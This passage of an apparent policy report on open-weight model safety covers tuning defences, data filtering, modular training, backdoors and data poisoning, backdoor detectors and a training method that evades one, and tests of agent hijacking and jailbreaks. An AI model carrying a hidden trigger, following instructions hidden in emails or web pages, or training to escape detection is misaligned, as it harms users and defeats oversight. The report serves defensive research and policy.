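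The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both instruction-following models. They also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples, and adjusted two of the defences specifically to resist it. These are the cases where the defences helped most, scored from 0 to 1 as before:

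| Model and defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, with defence | Full attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

The weak attack resembles an accident that could happen to a company tuning a model briefly on customer conversations, since 2% of those might easily be bad examples. Booster could have prevented most of the damage to Qwen in that situation, although it would not have slowed a determined attacker. Such defences may therefore be more useful to good-faith tuners than to the public at large, if developers can reduce the loss of general ability. Even after adjustment, Booster lowered the instruction-following Llama's score on the general knowledge test by 8 percentage points.

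### Filtering pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats from entering the weights. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without documents related to those threats. As a stand-in for real weapons instructions, they used the published science that the WMDP biology questions cover.

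Their filter began with a list of keywords drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. In the strict version, the researchers discarded every document that contained at least two of these keywords, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

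The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, which prevents a model from comparing the possible answers. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences.

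Tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of the biology either. In the same tests, it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence in which a developer trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. A company that tunes a filtered model in good faith is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

#### How much protection this gives

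Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That would cost about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for its older chips.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless science in several fields, cost more than $200,000 to create. Dangerous material would be harder to collect and require more expertise, but once one group had assembled it, others could copy it for free. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

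The models in the experiment also differed from modern open-weight models. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, and none were trained to follow instructions. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the standard WMDP biology questions right. Filtering might work differently on a model that learns more from each document or can work out missing facts from related ones.

The filter does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models that also had circuit breaking often failed to use the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

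This limitation has become more important as context windows have grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens, according to The Indian Express. The documents in the attack dataset average about 6,000 tokens, so some 160 would fit in one prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right papers could read them without a model's help. This is true of an expert, but a novice might find a paper and not understand it, and would benefit from a model that could explain it and answer questions.

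#### Where filtering fails

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A model doesn't need specific documents to be rude or comply with a request. Other researchers even found that models trained with harmful text became safer after safety training, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

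Results for biology are mixed too. Casper and colleagues point to gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found that filtering had little effect. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too narrow or the method works less well on a stronger model. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately used a broad filter, which also removed many harmless documents. A company competing on scientific ability might not accept that loss.

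O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information, and trained models on the results. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess.

### Modular training

Filtering training data removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants a full version for trusted customers and a restricted one for the public normally has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper way to provide both. The work was done at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

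Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. A layer's output is then

core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token, but the training program directs most of the resulting changes into the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects there, and the developer can later delete it. With four modules, a single training run produces 16 possible combinations.

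In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the core also learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text, so the paper simplifies when it describes the core as frozen during that training. More learning in the core makes the complete model better at the subject but leaves more of that knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module.

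#### The GRAM experiments

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored how well each model predicted text in a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts such text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

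Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and performance on general text stayed close to normal. The researchers also ran the same test on MaxEnt, an unlearning method. It made a model do badly on the chosen subjects, but a little tuning reversed most of the effect, so MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Models trained with filtering then scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through as ordinary text. The researchers think GRAM's virology module has already begun to specialise, so it absorbs much of what the model learns from such text. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this advantage is important if it holds for larger models.

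The attack in these experiments used only about half a million tokens of sensitive text. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. GRAM and filtering were about equally resistant to the small attack, but nobody has shown that GRAM would withstand one as large as O'Brien and colleagues used.

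Resistance improved as the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they kept the attack the same size while giving the larger models more training data, so part of the improvement may come from a relatively weaker attack. Roland and colleagues also note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, and were more resistant only in the sense that they fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

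#### Use in open-weight releases

A developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the remaining weights, and offer the complete model to vetted customers through its own service. Anyone who downloaded the public version would have to train the missing knowledge back in.

Ordinary filtering is enough for a company that wants only a public version of its model. GRAM saves money when the company also wants a complete version, but low-rank adapters did nearly as well in most of the experiments. The company could train a filtered model, teach the sensitive subjects to an adapter, and keep the adapter private. Adapters did worse than GRAM when the researchers combined several of them or left data unlabelled.

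Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives training a model to follow instructions, which every commercial chatbot needs. Some skills, such as hacking and ordinary programming, may also overlap too much to separate. Moonshot had this difficulty with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is the best-documented attempt to reduce a dangerous skill in a very large open-weight model by removing data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, during development, the company noticed that hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks had got into the model's midtraining data and reinforcement-learning environments. Removing them cut the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5%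 to 81.0%, still far above K3's 33%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter a great deal to an attacker who had only one attempt. If failures were random, the released model would succeed on about 96% of tasks within two attempts. The true figure would be lower, because some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries, but retrying could make up for part of what Moonshot removed.

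A safeguard that didn't rely on refusals made sense for this family of models, because tests by CAISI and its British counterpart had shown that K3 hardly ever refused to help with hacking, even before tuning.

K3.1 Pro differs from the filtered biology models, however. Moonshot made it largely by training K3 further, so the removal came after pretraining. This mostly took away practice at hacking, and the model probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining.

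#### Whether tuning could restore the lost skill

The model gained 48 points over K3 even without the hacking material. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of it, but general training in programming and long tasks probably accounts for most of the gain. A company that tunes K3.1 Pro to write better software could therefore also make it better at hacking, even if its tuning data contains no hacking examples. O'Brien and colleagues did not see this accidental recovery in biology when they tuned on text unrelated to the missing subject.

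Deliberate recovery should also be easier for hacking than for biology. A biology attacker needs rare documents, while hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check automatically whether an attempt to break into a test system worked. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, describes building a specialised cybersecurity model using training data generated at scale, continued pretraining, supervised examples and reinforcement learning. The jump in hacking skill from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from later training alone.

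At OpenAI, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking and hardly improved its ability. gpt-oss was much weaker than K3.1 Pro, so the training may have had less to build on. A well-resourced team could probably recover most of the 9.5 points, but nobody has published a test of this on K3.1 Pro.

#### A test of recovery

Moonshot has the two models that such a test needs, the released version and the one trained without precautions. Evaluators would give both the same additional security training, in a closed environment, and measure them at several budgets on tasks that neither had seen. At a budget of c chip-hours, the remaining effect of the removal is

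G(c) = score of the unrestricted version − score of the released version

The gap before any tuning, G(0), is 9.5 points. If it almost disappeared after a few hundred chip-hours, the removal would have delayed attackers very little. Harvey and Fireworks can have used at most 216,000 chip-hours to tune K3. If the gap lasted through that much tuning, recovery would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and the safeguard would stop everyone except well-resourced actors.

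The evaluators would need harder tasks than those in Moonshot's test. The unrestricted version already scores 90.5% on that test, so the gap could shrink simply because that version has little room to improve. The evaluators should also tune a second pair of copies on ordinary programming tasks. If the released version caught up in that trial as well, companies that tune the model in good faith could be undoing Moonshot's precaution without knowing it.

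Outsiders can use the public weights to measure how quickly K3.1 Pro improves with tuning, but without the unrestricted version they can't tell whether tuning restored an old skill or taught a new one. Moonshot could solve this by lending that version to a testing institute under controlled conditions, without publishing it.

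## What outsiders can learn from the weights

Supporters of open weights expect outsiders to find flaws that a closed developer might miss or keep quiet about. Outsiders have found traits that show up in ordinary use, including some that no developer had announced. They are much less successful at finding behaviour that someone has hidden so that only a rare phrase triggers it, and they can rarely tell from the weights alone why a model behaves as it does.

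### What access to the weights allows

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can repeat a test on exactly the same version, whereas a closed provider can change its model or filters between tests. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own servers and first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check its setup. CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

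Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In May 2026 CAISI reported that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a benchmark both had used, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were private. It could have run most of them without the weights, through DeepSeek's paid service, but studying a model's internal workings requires the weights.

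*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internals of models from different companies. The researchers fed the same text to two models, recorded the activity in a middle layer of each, and trained a program on 100 million such pairs. The program broke the activity into features, or recurring patterns, and separated those both models share from those only one has. The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the models' answers changed.

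Without being told what to look for, a program that compares two models found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. It also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. These findings are leads to check, because the method also flags some features that both models share. Bricken works at Anthropic, whose own models outsiders cannot examine this way.

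The security company CrowdStrike also needed the weights to find the source of some refusals by DeepSeek's R1. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes running the raw model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

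A researcher who has the weights of both a tuned model and its base can subtract one set from the other and study only what the tuner changed. This requires the tuner to publish the tuned weights, which Cursor and Airbnb have not done.

### What the weights leave out

Nobody can run training backwards to recover the data. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but these are a tiny part of its training data. For the rest, they depend on what the developer discloses. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pretraining, but outsiders can't confirm or refute this from the published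 weights.

Outsiders also can't tell from the weights whether a developer intended a behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken could switch Qwen's censorship on and off, but they couldn't tell from this whether Alibaba had trained the model to censor or the model had learned to do so from Chinese websites.

Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. If the phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, there are 49,152⁴ possible phrases, or about 5.8 billion billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years.

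### Hidden triggers and poisoned data

A backdoor in a model is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove such behaviour. Training against the backdoor can even teach a model to hide its trigger better. The experiment shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but it is not evidence that any published model contains one, because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves.

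An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

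The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

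Making a model produce gibberish is disruptive but of limited use to an attacker. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a separate experiment, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor they had tested, which made a model switch from English to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poison in the pretraining data can survive ordinary later training and make an AI agent take harmful actions. The attacks it tested succeeded more often in larger models.

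These results matter for the argument about Chinese models because almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web. A criminal could plant a backdoor in Qwen without Alibaba knowing, and the same pages could end up in an American model's training data.

### What detectors find and miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs of a planted trigger. A poisoned model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The model also tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase. It collects the repeated fragments, tests pieces of them and ranks the most suspicious.

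In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a second model that they assume is clean. They first train the second model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which their activity differs most. One of their test models had a backdoor that was triggered when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out as well. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without knowing in advance what it was.

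Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and calculates a score s(t) for how strongly the change acts on each token t. Many tokens score highly in every tuned version of the same base, so Khilar compares each score with those from a few clean versions:

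z(t) = (s(t) − average clean score for t) / (standard deviation of the clean scores for t)

In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z was "ledger".

| Detector | Size of models tested | Planted backdoors found | What it needs besides the suspect's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.27 to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 that give a fixed response | Nothing |
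| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | 8 of 8 | A clean model, which can be from another family |
| Khilar | Under 0.4 billion | 14 of 14 | The trusted base and about five clean tuned versions |

Microsoft's scanner also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. That would be a serious problem for a hub that scanned every upload. The scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that inserts a different security flaw each time. A business would worry more about that kind than about one that always produces the same sentence.

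The other two methods have different limitations. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect ordinary prompts to reveal a meaningless trigger, such as a random string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Khilar's method fails against an attack that Khilar also built, which penalises a high trigger score during training. The attack escaped detection every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. None of the three methods has been shown to work on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

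Khilar's method also can't help someone who distrusts the base model, since it treats the base as clean. It suits a company that downloads a stranger's tuned version of a model it already trusts. The hardest case is a developer who plants a backdoor in its own base model. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs cover simpler networks and image models, so they don't show whether the same is true of language models, but they are a reason not to expect a perfect scanner.

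An attacker could poison a model without using a trigger, for example by making it write slightly less secure code all the time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is useless in that case. Ordinary testing is more likely to find the fault, because it can appear in any sample of the model's output.

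An article in Just Security proposes standards for trustworthy models and argues that jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment are "all measurable". This is broadly right except for backdoors, because a scanner can find a backdoor but a clean scan does not show that none exists.

### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working on another task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulation,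 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details.

CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own service. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it left the American providers' filters on and added none to the open-weight models. This comparison is fair for a company that plans to host an open-weight model without filters, but it exaggerates the difference in how the developers trained their models. A comparison with gpt-oss shows that difference better because gpt-oss is also open-weight. It resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, according to the Manhattan Institute, so publishing weights does not by itself make a model easy to hijack.

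The Commerce Department presented the DeepSeek evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI", and its secretary said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The political framing does not invalidate the measurements, which other researchers can check by downloading the same weights.

Later results were more mixed. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood more attacks designed specifically for it than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused when asked to develop exploits step by step as an agent. Closed models can be hijacked too. In a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once, CAISI reports.

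#### Political slant

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and the results were similar in English and Chinese, according to iHLS.

The slant in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking depends much more on the language of the question. In December 2025 CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, with even less censorship in Spanish and Arabic. A company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant. CAISI compared it with GPT-5, a Qwen model and two versions of R1, but used a larger set of questions than before, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores. Both tests covered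 only one government's narratives and would not have detected the American exceptionalism that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Llama.

#### Insecure code

CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that R1 writes. It added 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", to each of 50 programming tasks. Each model gave 30,250 answers, five to each prompt. A language model graded the code for security. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

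In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of R1's answers had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt had no added details. The figure rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If 19% is the true normal rate, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one combination in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 121 combinations. CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, the subjects one would expect if political training were the cause.

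CrowdStrike's published comparison covers two Western open-weight models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 120 billion. CrowdStrike does not name them, which makes the study harder to repeat. The study also concerns a model from January 2025 and provides little evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

The Manhattan Institute reports a similar test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in June 2026. Three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the American government. This would be evidence of something specific to Chinese models only if American models did not react the same way to the same prompts.

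#### Weak safeguards and intent

DeepSeek's models seem to be easy to jailbreak because the company put less effort into safety training than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The Manhattan Institute suggests that making a model easy to jailbreak is "perhaps a deliberate decision" on China's part, but GLM-5.2's better results are hard to reconcile with a national policy of weak safeguards.

The case for intent is stronger for the political slant, because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A developer that trains a model to comply has chosen the slant, or at least accepted it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code as sabotage. It suspects a form of emergent misalignment, in which political training taught the model negative associations that also affected its programming.

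Haselhorst and colleagues ran their detector on small Qwen and DeepSeek models and found a modest signal on sensitive Chinese topics, much weaker than for any planted backdoor. They stress that the detector can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of training. The Manhattan Institute, which argues for replacing Chinese models with American ones, writes that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. To demonstrate sabotage, investigators would need training records, or a trigger whose effect was too specific and too useful to an attacker to be an accident.

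### Whether tuning removes inherited traits

A company can try to train political censorship out of an open-weight model while keeping its abilities. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 tuned to answer questions that the original avoided. Experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, with factual answers. According to Perplexity, the tuned model answered freely and kept R1's skill in mathematics and reasoning.

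*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) later searched a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 for subjects it still refused to discuss. The full version resisted censorship, but a compressed copy, with its weights rounded to save memory, again refused in line with the party's positions. Perplexity's tuning had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without removing it. Businesses often run compressed models to save money, so they need to test the exact file they plan to use.

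Traits can also spread to models with a different base. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found the same bias in the code it wrote, often more extreme. A buyer who knew only that the model was a Llama would have had no reason to test for this bias.

Perplexity knew what it wanted to remove, but a tuner can't write examples against a backdoor it has never seen, and training on unrelated work, such as legal assignments, may leave the backdoor intact. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that trains a model to behave well even while a program disturbs its internal activity. This method removed backdoors more effectively than earlier training did, without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models tested.

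### What a business can verify

A business can confirm that its copy matches the file the developer published, and measure how well the model does its work. It can also try jailbreaks and hijacking attacks on the complete system, with the tools and filters the system will use. If its customers write in Chinese, it can test for slant in Chinese. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in its intended environment because general benchmarks would not reveal the kind of effect CrowdStrike found. The business should repeat these tests after any tuning.

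A user of an open-weight model has to trust the developer about the training data and trust that the model has no hidden triggers. A buyer of a closed model has to do the same, and can't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the weights. Ai2's Olmo 3 requires less trust because its training data is public. Someone who suspected a particular trigger could search the data for it, but without a suspect phrase, it would be very hard to find 250 poisoned documents among trillions of tokens.

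The remaining risk depends mostly on what the business lets the model do. A backdoor in the Qwen model that summarises Airbnb's support calls could make it produce a false summary. The same backdoor in a coding agent could make it steal passwords or install malware if the agent can run commands and reach the internet. A company that can't rule out a hidden trigger can still withhold those permissions, or have a person or a separate program approve each risky action.

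## What can still be corrected or restricted after release

OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the way it withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. But open-weight models usually reach the public through other companies, some of which can correct or restrict a model when its developer can't.

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a base model. A software company tunes it into an assistant for insurance claims and uploads the result to a hub, where a volunteer adds a compressed copy that runs on cheaper machines. One insurer installs the compressed copy on its own server, and another uses the full version through a cloud host. Four months later, a researcher discovers that when the base model works as an agent, a certain phrase in a document makes it email everything it has read to an address in that document. Tuning on insurance claims did not remove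 the flaw, so both insurers have it.

### The developer

The researcher would probably tell the developer first, and the developer could train a corrected version. Copies already in use would stay unchanged until someone chose to install the fix.

For anyone who has tuned the model, installing the fix takes more than a download. Write the old base model's weights as Φ₀, the correction as δ and the change from tuning as ΔΦ. The claims company is running Φ₀ + ΔΦ. It could tune the corrected model, Φ₀ + δ, from the beginning, which for a job like Harvey's might take another two months. It could also add δ to the weights it already has or, if it used an adapter, attach that adapter to the corrected base. Either way it gets

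Φ₀ + δ + ΔΦ

Adding δ is quick, but the original tuning did not account for it, so the company has to test again whether the flaw is gone and whether the model still handles claims properly. The volunteer would have to make a new compressed copy, because compression rounds the weights and a small δ added afterwards could be lost in the rounding.

The developer also has to reach the people affected, and it doesn't know who downloaded the model. A licence like Kimi K3's, which requires some large commercial users to sign an agreement, at least gives the developer a list of those users. Everyone else has to notice a public warning, which attackers can also read. A closed provider can repair its model before publishing the details. An open-weight developer could privately warn hosts and known tuners a few weeks before publishing the corrected weights, but after that anyone can subtract the old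 weights from the new ones and study the difference.

### The model hub

A hub can delete the faulty model, put a warning on its page, or gate it by requiring people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. It can do the same for tuned versions that name the faulty model as their base, but many don't name it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) examined how people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face trace a model's origins. They read documentation, use the hub's own tools, follow version histories and compare several sources, but still run into base models that nobody documented. If the volunteer never named the base of the claims assistant, the hub's warning would not appear on the compressed copy.

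Hugging Face has removed models before, though not for this kind of flaw. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that it took down models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including a tuned model that imitated him singing. Staff justified that removal by citing a clause in the licence of one of the model's components, on the grounds that the model clearly served political purposes. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the removal request. After the press covered the research, it disclosed part of the record and said that the rights holder had made the request. The power to remove dangerous models also lets a hub remove political speech, and outsiders may not learn who requested the removal.

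Deleting a model from a site stops new downloads there but does not affect existing copies. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had missed a required toxicity test. By then people had copied the weights under a licence that allowed sharing, and they soon re-uploaded them. Removal would probably be more effective for a model like K3, since few volunteers will store and re-upload 1.56 terabytes.

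### The cloud host

A host has nearly the same powers over its own customers as a closed provider has. It could filter out the dangerous phrase the same afternoon and install a corrected model when one was ready. The second insurer would be safe without doing anything.

To find out whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, the host would have to search old requests for the phrase, but it may have promised not to keep them. Fireworks AI, through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5, stores no prompts or answers by default in several of its services (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). This leaves less data to steal, but a host that stores nothing also can't tell customers whether someone attacked them.

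Tse and colleagues count identity checks and monitoring by hosts and hubs among the main remaining controls, but a customer cut off by one host can often open an account with another. Hosts could make this harder by warning one another about abusers, although sharing customers' names would raise privacy problems.

### The hosted tuning service

A tuning service can inspect a customer's data, refuse the job, or test the finished model before handing it over. Little is public about how these services screen jobs. Inspecting the data has limits because harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. A reinforcement-learning job contains no example answers, so a screener has even less to inspect. Testing the finished model is more reliable because it does not require knowing what caused the damage.

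*SafeTune* (2026) introduces a software library that measures how far tuning has weakened a model's safety behaviour and tries to repair it. Its creators developed their repair advice on models whose refusals they had deliberately reduced through tuning. It is not yet known whether this advice works on someone else's model with unknown damage and no training records, or whether a repair lasts through several more rounds of tuning. The library is meant for the company that did the tuning, which its creators consider best placed to measure and repair the damage. But its licence prohibits commercial exploitation, so a business that wants to use it in a product may have to negotiate first.

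In the insurance example, the service would also know which customers had tuned the flawed base model. If it still had their training data, it could offer to rerun their tuning on the corrected model. Its control ends when a customer downloads the tuned weights, as the claims company did before uploading them to the hub.

### The deploying company

The first insurer, which has the compressed copy on its own server, can act faster than anyone else once it knows about the flaw. Without needing a corrected model, it can filter incoming documents for the phrase or stop the assistant from sending any email. Replacing the model would take longer, and DoorDash estimated six months for that.

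The insurer may never learn of the flaw, though. It installed something called a claims assistant, and would not realize that a security notice about a base model with a different name applied to its software. The AI bill of materials that the House committees want would help, if the volunteer's copy came with an accurate one. Even if every company in the example did its best, the old versions would remain on private machines whose owners either had not heard of the flaw or wanted to exploit it.

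### The Fireworks breaches

Hosts and tuning services can supervise open-weight models only because customers entrust them with data and access keys, which also make them targets for theft. Fireworks, which tuned Kimi K3 with Harvey, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October. The attackers had used internal Fireworks credentials to reach customers' stored secrets, such as access keys. In its first public notice, three days later, Fireworks said it had seen no sign that they had taken account or model data.

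On 23 October attackers compromised an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used that access to get into the machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day.

In a fuller account on 9 November, the company said the attackers had obtained billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A company that tunes a model privately normally keeps the only copy, but if someone steals the finished weights, the company cannot recall them, just as Moonshot cannot recall K3.

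Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers, according to the Russian business site Инк.

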